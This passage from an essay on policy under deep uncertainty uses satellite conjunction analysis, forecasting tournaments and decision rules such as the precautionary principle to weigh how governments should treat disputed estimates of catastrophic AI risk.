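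In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 predictions for objects heading for a direct hit, with σ set to 100 m. Of these predictions, 99.5% put the objects more than 10 m apart, and 2% led to a calculated collision probability below one in 10,000. An operator who took that threshold to mean one wrong dismissal in 10,000 would therefore overlook about 200 times as many of these collisions as expected.

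When the best estimate is a near miss, the calculated probability of a collision first rises as the data improve and then usually falls. Carpenter and colleagues cite the asteroid 2024 YR4 as an example. Its calculated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3% in February 2025, then fell almost to zero as astronomers measured its orbit more precisely.

Balch and colleagues also proved a general result, the false confidence theorem. Whatever the truth is, there is some false claim to which a method of this kind will almost always give a high probability. The proof uses a tiny circle around the true position. The claim that the position lies outside the circle is false, but the circle is so small that any smooth spread of probability falls almost entirely outside it. As *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) emphasizes, the theorem shows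 only that such claims exist. The theorem matters for satellites because the region that means a collision is tiny compared with the error, which makes "they will miss each other" a claim of this type.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians use probability to express how strongly someone should believe a claim, given their prior knowledge and the data. Most see no paradox here. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* points out that he knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers but can safely predict that he will not win. Likewise, because space is vast and satellites are small, an operator who knows very little about two objects can predict that they will probably miss each other.

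Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare this with two cars in a large car park. If all anyone knows is that both cars are somewhere in it, they are probably not side by side. That conclusion rests only on the size of the car park, and a single look could overturn it.

Bayesians and their critics are partly answering different questions. Balch and colleagues ask how often an operator will overlook a coming collision, and with bad data this happens often. Bayesians ask how often a collision follows a given reading. If the 0.5% figure is right, about one in 200 encounters with that reading ends in a collision. Better tracking would raise the figure steeply for that encounter and lower it for most of the others, so the average risk would stay the same. An operator doesn't have to treat 0.5% as safe, since it is fifty times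 the common threshold.

But the figure is right only if the starting assumption is right. Carpenter and colleagues show that the standard formula gives a Bayesian probability only if every relative position was equally likely before the measurement. They find that limiting the assumption to a realistic region of space usually changes the result little. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that sums of these probabilities may still not match the long-run frequency of collisions.

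Dozens of close approaches take place every day in low orbits, but collisions between tracked satellites are extremely rare. An operator who says "we know little, so they will probably miss" is relying on that record. Someone who makes the same argument about superintelligence has no such record and must argue about reference classes instead. The satellite example therefore supports Alexander's criticism, even for readers who fully accept the Bayesian reply, because ignorance leaves the risk low only when there is independent evidence that it was low to begin with.

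The example also counts against a careful-sounding remark that pessimists make. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical person who says "I don't know much about this subject" and adds that putting the probability of danger below 10% would be overconfident. The person's ignorance doesn't set a minimum probability, and the true one could be one in a million.

Hejduk and colleagues label a low collision probability "Safe" when it comes from good data and "No Conclusion" when it comes from bad data, but they advise operators not to move a satellite in either case. Operators already accept the danger from debris too small to track, which accounts for about 95% of possible collisions, so a few more doubtful cases add little risk.

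### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that nobody has good enough grounds for any figure. Their 2024 essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is about governments' use of forecasts and does not object to forecasting for research or private decisions. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom must be able to justify the limits to them, so a forecaster whose number supports such a policy must be able to explain the number to a sceptic. They consider three ways of doing so.

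Forecasters can estimate a probability from past cases, as car insurers do. Insurers' estimates might differ by 20% or so depending on which drivers they compare. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can learn from these whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

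A forecaster can use theory to estimate the probability of an event that nobody has observed. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size grows, so they can estimate how often a huge one will strike. They can use physics to work out roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power that human-level AI would need, but this is based on guesses about the brain and gives no information about the chance of losing control of AI.

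This leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and only a quarter of the superforecasters went above 1%. The participants had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons they gave and found no quantitative models of how a catastrophe would come about, only speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI system might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

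If estimates differ this much, many of them must be badly wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. Whether the disagreement matters depends on the decision. The medians differ by a factor of eight, but even the lower one is 38 times the collision risk at which operators commonly move a satellite, so someone who considers both figures intolerable doesn't need to choose between them.

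Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that forecasters who are unsure of their estimate have a reason to report the upper end of their range, because scoring rules penalize giving a very low probability to something that then happens.

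Wide uncertainty about a small risk raises the probability a forecaster should assign to it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%. The middle value is 0.1%, but the forecaster should consider the event about 3.4% likely, because that is the average of the three. Reporting the average therefore doesn't exaggerate the risk.

### Exposing a forecaster who exaggerates

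A good track record might show which forecasters to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record could reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine a forecaster F who always gives the true probability, and a forecaster G who does the same but never goes below 1%. F and G forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would it take before F had a 95% chance of scoring better than G?

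Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave probability q to what happened gets ln q. G's minimum, ε = 0.01, affects only about one question in a hundred, and lowers G's score very little even there. F's average advantage per question is therefore on the order of ε², or 0.0001, while luck makes each score vary far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the number of forecasts needed is on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the number is about a trillion.

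The numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so one of them may get luckier questions. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%. By a rough calculation, the average advantage per question and its variance are then both about ε²/4, so F needs about 11/ε² questions, or roughly 100,000. If the judges use only questions whose true probability is below 1%, about 1,000 are enough.

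The smaller number makes sense without the algebra, because on 1,000 such questions G predicts at least ten events and only about five happen. The error is even easier to detect when a forecaster says 1% and the true probability is one in a million. After 300 questions with no events, the forecaster's figures begin to look wrong, because if they were right, the chance of seeing no events would be only 5%.

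Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the exaggeration is "empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong. They also object that skill at ordinary forecasts may not carry over to forecasts about superintelligence. That objection remains, and it also applies to Aschenbrenner's argument.

### What numbers are good for

Defenders of extinction forecasts reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development and say they are "likely to increase x-risk", the risk of an existential catastrophe. One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident about what would raise it. They could answer that people can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size, but they would then need to give the public an argument for the direction.

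Numbers also make contradictions easier to find. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. He gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, and says that after such an attack he would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times his total. The contradiction would have been harder to notice if he had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried".

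Forecasters also don't always need a clean reference class. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This shows that a group can learn from scattered evidence about an unusual event, though war has far more precedents than superintelligence does, and the question about Ukraine was resolved within weeks.

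People misread numbers as well as words. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. This baffled specialists, because a 15% chance of disaster is terrifying for most purposes.

Ngo thinks that some disagreements about probabilities arise because people follow different norms for stating them. People who follow what he calls "inside view norms" report what their own model of the world implies. Those who follow "Knightian norms" first allow for flaws and gaps in their model that they can't identify. He describes a conversation in which one person puts the risk from AI at 90% because she sees hardly any paths to survival. The other replies that nobody can forecast so precisely, and they never discuss the paths. Ngo suggests saying "I see very few plausible ways for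 us to survive", which listeners can examine regardless of their views about unknowns.

Ngo suggests that people who must give numbers under Knightian norms could report three: the chance that the claim is true, the chance that it is false, and a share for what their model leaves out. If the person in his example reserves 30% for unknowns, her 90% chance of catastrophe becomes 63%, which leaves 7% for survival. He admits that people often add the reserved share to the side without the burden of proof. In this example, the chance of catastrophe would then be 63% if the pessimists have to prove their case and 93% if the optimists do.

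A more principled method is to ask what she would believe if her model turned out to be useless, and to use that as a fallback:

overall chance = (1 − share for unknowns) × model's estimate + share for unknowns × fallback

With a fallback of 20%, her overall estimate is 69%. An optimist whose model gives 1% gets 6.7% with the same share and fallback. Allowing for unknowns therefore lowers the pessimist's estimate and raises the optimist's. As another commenter on Ngo's post observes, doubt about a model is reassuring only if the fallback is reassuring too, so an optimist who relies on unknowns needs a reason for a low fallback.

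### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some theorists think it is a mistake to insist on a single number. *Knightian uncertainty*, a paper on decision theory and regulation, argues that this kind of uncertainty is real and that AI may be a case of it. People who face it can use imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief as a range. A person who knows nothing about bloxors, for example, would answer "somewhere between 0 and 100%". That answer stays the same no matter how finely they divide the possibilities, so it passes the test that the list of a hundred outcomes and the 50% rule both fail.

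Balch and colleagues reach a similar view from the satellite problem. Ordinary probabilities must add up to 100%, so assigning only 0.5% to a collision means assigning 99.5% to safety. They recommend separating belief, the degree to which the evidence supports a claim, from plausibility, the degree to which it fails to rule the claim out. When the best estimate is a direct hit and σ is 100 m, their approach gives a collision a belief of 0.5% and a plausibility of 100%, and gives safety a belief of zero. Bad data then lead to almost no confidence either way, which is how most people would describe the situation.

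Admitting ignorance in this way can cause many false alarms. Hejduk and colleagues tested a related rule on past close approaches of twelve NASA satellites. The rule requires action whenever the region that contains the true position with 95% confidence touches the danger zone. Two days before the closest approach, the ordinary threshold required action in 48 cases and this rule in 364, nearly all of which would have been false alarms.

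Representing complete ignorance as a range of probabilities has its own problem, which is that evidence can never narrow the range. Suppose a person starts with every value between 0 and 100% and then sees evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by a thousand. A starting value of one in a billion becomes about one in a million. But the range also contained one in a trillion, which becomes about one in a billion. Every other value is likewise replaced by one that started lower, so the range stays the same.

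To learn anything, people have to start with a narrower range. If they put the probability of a dangerous world between 1% and 50%, evidence ten times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one lowers the range to between 0.1% and 9%. They then have to defend the ends of their range as much as they would a single number, and the same applies to Irving's range of 10% to 90%.

Bayesians object that every choice implies a probability, because someone who acts to avoid a danger must think it likely enough to justify the action. But the choice shows only that the person's estimate is above some threshold, and a whole range can be above it. Suppose a government would adopt a certain measure only if the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 were more than 2%. Irving's entire range is above 2%, so he can support the measure, and an official whose range runs from 0 to 1% can reject it just as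 firmly. A range from 0.38% (the superforecasters' median) to 3% (the AI experts' median) includes the threshold, so an official who holds it has to decide on other grounds.

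## Choosing a policy when probabilities are disputed

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of an AI catastrophe, a government would still need a decision rule, a way to turn beliefs and values into a choice. Two officials who know equally little about AI can reach opposite conclusions if one compares the average results of different policies and the other considers only the worst case.

### A threshold for action

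A common rule is to adopt a measure if the harm it would prevent on average is greater than its cost. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe without the measure, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C its cost. The measure prevents an average loss of p × r × L, so it is worth adopting if

p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units. The units and costs are invented. The table lists the probability of catastrophe above which each measure is worth its cost.

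| Cost of the measure | It removes half the risk | It removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 50% |

A measure that costs 1 and removes half the risk has a threshold of 2%. This lies between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' median of 3%, so a government considering it has to decide whom to believe. If the measure costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.2%. Both medians exceed that, so the government can act without settling the dispute. For measures that remove half the risk, the choice between the two medians matters only if the cost is between 0.19 and 1.5. Both groups should accept cheaper measures and reject more expensive ones.

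The share of the risk that a pause would remove, r, matters as much as the probability. Irving thinks a pause would give developers time to use safer methods, while Cowen thinks a rival would carry on regardless. If Cowen is right, r could be close to zero for a pause by one country, and even Irving's 50% would not justify much. If the rival were also more careless, r would be negative and no probability could justify the pause.

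People also disagree about the size of the loss, since some count only people alive today and others include everyone who might ever be born. Raising the loss from 100 to 10,000 lowers every threshold in the table by a factor of a hundred. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the extreme version of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs any finite sacrifice. If the loss is infinite, the threshold is zero and the probability estimates no longer affect the decision.

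One of their readers noticed a difficulty with p itself. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid on its way to Earth and were sure a mission could divert it. The chance of an impact would be about zero, but only if the mission went ahead, so the low chance would be no reason to cancel it. Astronomers can avoid the confusion by calculating the risk of an impact if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions.

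Probabilities can still inform AI policy, because forecasters can give two estimates, one with a particular policy and one without it. A forecaster who puts a risk at 3% may already be assuming that governments will regulate AI, in which case the estimate without regulation would be higher.

### When uncertainty itself raises the expected harm

Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, argue that uncertainty about global warming is a reason to worry more, though people often treat uncertainty as a reason to put off action. They assume that each degree of warming does more damage than the one before, and their argument doesn't require an agreed probability of disaster.

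The same reasoning applies to the speed of AI progress. Suppose the harm equals the square of the speed, again in invented units. If the speed will certainly be 4, the harm is 16. If it is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the average speed is still 4, but the average harm is (4 + 36)/2 = 20. If it is equally likely to be 0 or 8, the average harm is 32. The average harm rises because going faster than 4 adds more harm than going slower by the same amount removes. With this curve, the average harm always equals the square of the average speed plus the variance, a measure of how spread out the possible speeds are. More generally, Jensen's inequality shows that uncertainty raises the average harm for a given average speed whenever the harm curve gets steeper as it rises.

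Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated the effect of greater uncertainty about the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. They kept the average at 3 °C and raised the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5 °C. With damage equal to the square of the warming, average damage rose from 9.3 to 14.8. The chance of more than 5 °C rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. Greater uncertainty also made a mild outcome more likely, with the chance of less than 2 °C rising from about 1% to 42.5%. Average damage still rose because the hot outcomes, though rarer, did so much more damage than the mild ones.

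In economists' models of climate damage, each additional degree of warming generally does more harm than the last. Nobody has measured whether the harm from AI rises in the same way as progress speeds up. It plausibly does, since courts, schools and security teams can adapt to some change each year but may fail if it comes much faster. But if the harm is human extinction, it must level off at some point, because it can't exceed the death of everyone.

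Each row in the table below has an average speed of 4. The capped harm is the square of the speed for speeds up to 4 and stays at 16 for higher speeds. The last two columns show two kinds of benefit minus the uncapped harm.

| Possible speeds | Harm | Capped harm | Net benefit if benefits are 10 × speed | Net benefit if benefits are 2 × speed² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for certain | 16 | 16 | 24 | 16 |
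| 2 or 6, equally likely | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 or 8, equally likely | 32 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

If harm has a maximum, uncertainty about the speed of progress lowers the expected harm for someone whose best estimate is already fast enough to cause the worst outcome, because slower progress could reduce the harm and faster progress could not add to it. Similarly, in the satellite problem, a worse measurement lowers the calculated risk if the best estimate is a direct hit.

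If benefits grow in proportion to speed, uncertainty raises the average harm but leaves the average benefit unchanged. The result can also reverse if benefits curve upward more steeply than harms, because uncertainty then makes fast development more attractive. An optimist might defend such a curve by arguing that each discovery AI makes will speed up the next. Venture capitalists similarly put money into unpredictable companies because they can lose only what they invested but may gain many times as much. That limit on losses protects investors in an AI company but not bystanders harmed by its product.

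Jensen's inequality therefore can't settle the dispute over AI until someone gives a reason to prefer one curve over another. It also compares cases with the same average, but learning that a subject is poorly understood may change the average as well as the spread.

Lewandowsky and colleagues extend the argument to disagreement among experts, holding the average of their estimates fixed. The wider the estimates spread, the more likely it is that the true risk is very high. This matters to a government that wants to keep the risk below some limit, but not to one that uses the threshold rule, because the expected loss is proportional to p. An official who gives equal weight to estimates of 0.38% and 3% should act as if the probability were 1.69%, and should do the same if the estimates were 0% and 3.38%.

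The choice between these rules would make a large difference to what the town spends on its sea wall. If engineers expect the sea to rise by half a metre, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, the town has to raise the wall by about a metre to keep the risk of flooding at its current level. That calculation doesn't need a damage curve, but it assumes that the town should keep the risk constant whatever the extra half-metre of wall costs.

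### Worst cases

If nobody trusts the probabilities, a government could use a rule that doesn't need them. The simplest is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule can favour the less cautious option, though people usually assume it favours caution. The table gives the losses for the measure that costs 1 and only sometimes works.

| What is true | Loss if development goes ahead | Loss if the government slows it |
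|---|---|---|
| AI is safe | 0 | 1 |
| AI is dangerous, and slowing prevents the disaster | 100 | 1 |
| AI is dangerous, and slowing fails to prevent it | 100 | 101 |

The worst outcome of going ahead is a loss of 100 and the worst outcome of slowing is a loss of 101, so the rule favours going ahead, however likely the middle row is.

Another rule compares choices by their regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best option in the same circumstances. The maximum regret is 99 for going ahead, in the middle row, and 1 for slowing, so a government that wants to minimize its maximum regret should slow development. But suppose we add a fourth row, in which AI would have been safe but the slowdown lets a careless rival build a dangerous system first. The losses in that row are 0 for going ahead and 101 for slowing. The maximum regret of slowing rises to 101, so going ahead now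 has the lower maximum regret. Because neither rule uses probabilities, a far-fetched row counts as much as a likely one, and anyone who can think of a new disaster can change the result.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known cautious rule in public policy is the precautionary principle, which has many versions. A mild one, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. This rules out one bad argument for delay, but it does not put the burden of proof on anybody. A government also has to know roughly what a measure costs and achieves before it can call the measure cost-effective, so someone who applied Principle 15 to AI would still need something like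 the threshold rule.

*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a much stricter version but applies it to far fewer cases. Under its rule, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the public everywhere unless it is almost certain to be safe, and its proponents must prove this. The rule covers only ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. The paper accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else. It treats small-scale nuclear power as an ordinary risk because engineers have studied it closely and an accident would stay fairly local. It puts genetically modified crops under the strict rule because they can crossbreed with wild plants and the changes can't be undone.

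Part of their case is that small risks add up when they are repeated. A gamble with a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin looks reasonable, but a society that takes 10,000 such gambles has a 63% chance of being ruined, and if it never stops, ruin is practically certain. This depends on the risk staying about the same each time. If each gamble were half as risky as the one before, the total chance would never reach two in 10,000, no matter how many gambles the society took. How well the argument applies to AI depends on whether developers learn enough from each generation of systems to make the next much safer.

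The other part is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. This creates a problem for the rule, because any other option that carries some chance of ruin also carries infinite expected harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, raised the general objection to strong versions of the principle a decade earlier. He argued that in the cases that matter, every step, including doing nothing, creates a risk, so the principle "leads in no direction at all".

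Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. A person who crosses a road risks one life, and an accident does not spread to everyone else. This is a good answer when only one of the options could end in ruin. They use it against the claim that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent hunger, arguing that hunger does not risk global ruin and can be reduced in other ways.

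The reply works less well for AI if Cowen is right that more intelligence would help with other threats to human survival. A world that held back AI might be less able to stop an engineered pandemic, so ruin would be possible either way. Taleb and colleagues can dismiss natural dangers because life has survived them for three billion years, but that argument doesn't cover engineered viruses. A government choosing between two courses that could both end in ruin has to judge which is more likely to do so, and Taleb and colleagues meant their rule to make that comparison unnecessary.

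Their standard of proof is also hard to reconcile with their view that in some complex systems no controlled experiment can reveal all the possible consequences, so some risks will stay unknown. If advanced AI is such a system, no developer could ever show with near-certainty that it is safe. The rule would then amount to a permanent ban, which is more than Irving or most other supporters of a pause ask for.

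Taleb and colleagues add that people who distrust scientific models should be more careful, because wider uncertainty puts more probability on ruin. That is true if the expected outcome is safe, but if the expected outcome is already ruin, wider uncertainty makes survival more likely, as in the capped example.

They also advise governments to prevent harm by removing its cause rather than by adding new interventions, which have unforeseen effects of their own. This reasoning supports a company's decision not to train a model much more than it supports a worldwide agency that inspects data centres to enforce a pause, because the agency would be a large new intervention.

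### Policies that hold up in many futures

A government can also look for a policy that does acceptably well in every future it considers plausible, even if, for each future, some other policy would do better. Planners call such a policy robust. A rain jacket is a robust choice for a walk in Leeds because it is rarely disastrous, even though other clothes would be better in a heatwave or a snowstorm.

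In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) applies the idea to ministries, courts and other public bodies. He starts from scenarios published by the OECD, which found too little evidence to rule out either a slowdown or an acceleration in AI progress by 2030. He argues that public bodies should therefore have rules that remain usable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up. His main proposal is to set triggers in advance, so that a certain capability or pattern of incidents automatically leads to stricter access controls, an independent review or a suspension. He also wants officials to review the arrangements every three or six months.

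A measure can be worth adopting at a lower probability of disaster if it takes effect only when a warning sign appears. Suppose that watching for warning signs costs 0.1, and that there is a one-in-ten chance of seeing one and having to slow development at a cost of 1. The average cost is then 0.2. If the warning comes in time for four out of five disasters, and slowing prevents half of those, the policy removes 40% of the risk. It is worth adopting if p is above 0.2/(0.4 × 100) = 0.5%, compared with 2% for slowing development at once. The threshold is lower because development isn't slowed in the nine cases out of ten where no warning appears. This advantage disappears if the warning usually comes too late.

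Xavier did not test his framework on any public body. The list of futures is also a weak point, because a policy that copes with every scenario on the list may fail in one that nobody included. Unlike the worst-case rules, though, a search for robust policies doesn't have to let a far-fetched scenario determine the choice. A government can accept a poor result in one far-fetched future for the sake of good results in the rest, but it has to make a rough judgement of probability to call that future far-fetched.

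### The case for early rules in a complex system

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that AI's unpredictability is a reason to regulate it early. The paper argues that AI has the typical features of a complex system, in which many parts interact to produce effects that nobody could infer from the parts alone. New abilities can appear without warning as models grow. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), for example, had much the same structure as earlier models but could pick up a new task from a few examples. Failures can also be linked. Models that write insecure code tend to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and a flaw in one widely used model reaches every product built on it.

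They draw three conclusions for governments:

- Regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale.
- Rules should change as information comes in.
- Regulators should accept weaker evidence when a system is complex, for instance by tightening a safety standard after the interim results of a test instead of waiting for the final report.

Kolt and colleagues argue for acting on weaker evidence because each delay multiplies harm that spreads from one system to the next, whereas the burdens of acting early usually just add up. Suppose the damage from a fault starts at 1 unit and doubles every week, while a safeguard imposes a burden of 1 unit a week. After six weeks, the damage has reached 64 units and the total burden is 6. They compare this situation to a pandemic, where closing a border does most good before anyone knows much about the disease and little good once the disease is everywhere.

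The comparison depends on the type of rule. An extra round of testing costs about the same each time, but a rule that slows research can have costs that multiply too. If a restriction lowered economic growth from 3% to 2% a year, the economy after fifty years would have been about 63% larger without it. Someone who expects AI to raise growth will see a pause as having this kind of cost. Kolt and colleagues say only that the costs of early action are "often" additive, and they accept that the argument is weaker for AI systems with few connections to anything else.

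They also criticize the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk by its actual or "reasonably foreseeable" effects, because they worry about the effects nobody foresees. For the same reason, they distrust detailed rules that try to cover every contingency and prefer broad standards that leave room for judgement. With Xavier's automatic triggers, by contrast, a company can tell in advance what will set one off, but officials have to guess the right warning signs before any appear.

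### Whether complexity undermines the rules too

If AI is too complex to predict, so are the effects of regulating it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) describes how a regulation could have unintended effects. A government wants to prevent discrimination in hiring, so it classifies automated hiring systems as high-risk and requires audits. Companies respond by dividing the decision among several programs and a human reviewer, so that each part falls below the legal threshold. The auditors find nothing wrong with any single part, and the rule appears to succeed because everyone complies with it, but the parts together still discriminate. Meanwhile, small companies that can't afford the lawyers leave the market.

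This scenario is invented, and Paz offers no data on how often such things happen. But the mechanism is familiar from taxes and other rules with sharp thresholds. Paz wants regulators to expect such reactions, test rules in simulations and keep revising them, and he does not conclude that they should leave AI alone.

A more general argument against the planner is Hayek's view that no observer can collect everything the people in a market know. Economists call this the knowledge problem. Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" explains how prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it.

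A regulator who tries to decide which uses of AI are worth having faces a serious objection, because an official in a capital city can't know that a certain model saves a rural nurse two hours a day. The objection has less force against a simple cap on the computing power used in the largest training runs, because whoever sets the cap doesn't need to know who values what. They do need to know that the danger lies in large training runs, and a cap would miss dangers from elsewhere.

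Hayek's alternative also works only for things that have a price. The price a customer pays for a model doesn't reflect a small risk to people who never bought it. Governments can sometimes put such a risk into the price by making companies liable for damage, which forces them to buy insurance. That remedy fails for the largest risks, because nobody can collect damages after an extinction.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer applies a similar outlook to technology in his book *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014. He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that society should deal with problems as they arise, unless there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. In his view, a government that plans around worst cases also prevents the best ones. Since nobody can foresee which ideas will work, society should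 let many people try many things and keep what succeeds.

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Thierer and Taleb are closer on this point than they seem, because Taleb and colleagues also think progress comes from small experiments, and ask only that a mistake should not reach the whole system. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice meets that condition, but a system that could copy itself across the internet would not. The two approaches therefore lead to different advice about AI mainly because their supporters disagree about how far a failure could spread, which depends on the systems themselves.

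Complexity alone favours neither side, since developers cannot foresee the effects of releasing a system any better than regulators can foresee the effects of restricting it. Irreversibility, however, can favour one side. A parliament can repeal a bad rule next year, though the repeal may come too late for small companies that have closed, and large companies may by then defend the rule because it protects them. Paz warns that early rules can set an industry on a path that is hard to change with later rules. Still, societies have recovered from this kind of harm many times, and it counts more against rules with high fixed costs than against rules in general.

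### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor demand that governments justify limits on freedom, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. The standard is high because the justification can't rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They ask for more justification when a policy imposes a heavy burden and that burden falls unevenly. One of their examples is a limit on releasing models openly, which would require the people and companies that benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative danger.

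This burden also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor examine what might lead forecasters to exaggerate the risk but not what might lead them to understate it. People use high estimates to argue for restrictions, so those are the estimates that need defending. Narayanan and Kapoor say low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them to argue for restrictions.

They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", and they want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. Better protection for hospital computers would be one such policy, because ordinary criminals already attack them.

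One of their readers asked whether policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Almost any policy that helps when the risk is negligible will pass this test, but it may help far too little when the risk is high. Suppose better computer security prevents enough ordinary crime to cover its cost and also removes 2% of the risk of a catastrophe. The alternative is the slowdown that costs 1 and removes half the risk. The table shows what each policy would save on average, after subtracting its cost.

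| Probability of catastrophe | Better security | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 0.01 | −0.81 |
| 3% | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 4 |

A government that adopts only the security measure avoids wasting 0.81 units if the superforecasters' median is right. If the probability is 10%, it loses 3.8 units that the slowdown would have saved. It makes sense to start with policies that would help even if the risk is low, since hardly anyone has a reason to object to them. But a government that never goes beyond those policies is in effect assuming that the risk is low.

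People might also ask the developer of a new technology to justify the danger it puts them in, since they have not agreed to it. Lewandowsky and colleagues make a related point about the climate, that carrying on as before is a decision to add more greenhouse gases and not a neutral starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still hold that the state needs a special reason to use force against its citizens. But states already use force to stop people from endangering others. In many countries a drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while a novelist doesn't have to show that a book is harmless. The dispute is partly about whether a frontier model is more like the medicine or the book.

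The standard of proof can matter more than who has to meet it. Taleb and colleagues ask developers for near-certainty, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments for reasons that no reasonable person could reject. Under deep uncertainty, neither side can meet such a high standard, so whoever has the burden of proof loses before anyone looks at the evidence.

Requiring stronger justification for more burdensome measures avoids this. The threshold rule already works that way, and Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write that forecasts need less justification when the policies based on them have lower stakes. A modest case would then be enough for a duty to report accidents, though a long pause would need a very strong one.

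When courts assign the burden of proof, they sometimes consider which side has better access to the facts. Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else. METR, for example, had to rely on the evidence that Anthropic was willing to let it publish. A government could therefore require developers to disclose their test results while still having to justify any restriction itself. Disclosure is much less burdensome than a pause, so even people who think the risk is small could accept it.

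## Asking whether waiting will supply the missing knowledge

Xavier's triggers and a duty to disclose test results help only if useful evidence arrives while governments can still act on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that such evidence usually arrives too late.

### The Collingridge dilemma

To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know what those effects are and be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought they can rarely do both at once. While a technology is new, they can change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, "control has become costly and slow".

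Collingridge's example, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everybody knows about the smog, but cities, jobs and other industries depend on cars, so changing cars means changing all of them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the knowledge comes late because young technologies are still changing and many of their effects appear only after people have used them widely and arranged their lives and businesses around them.

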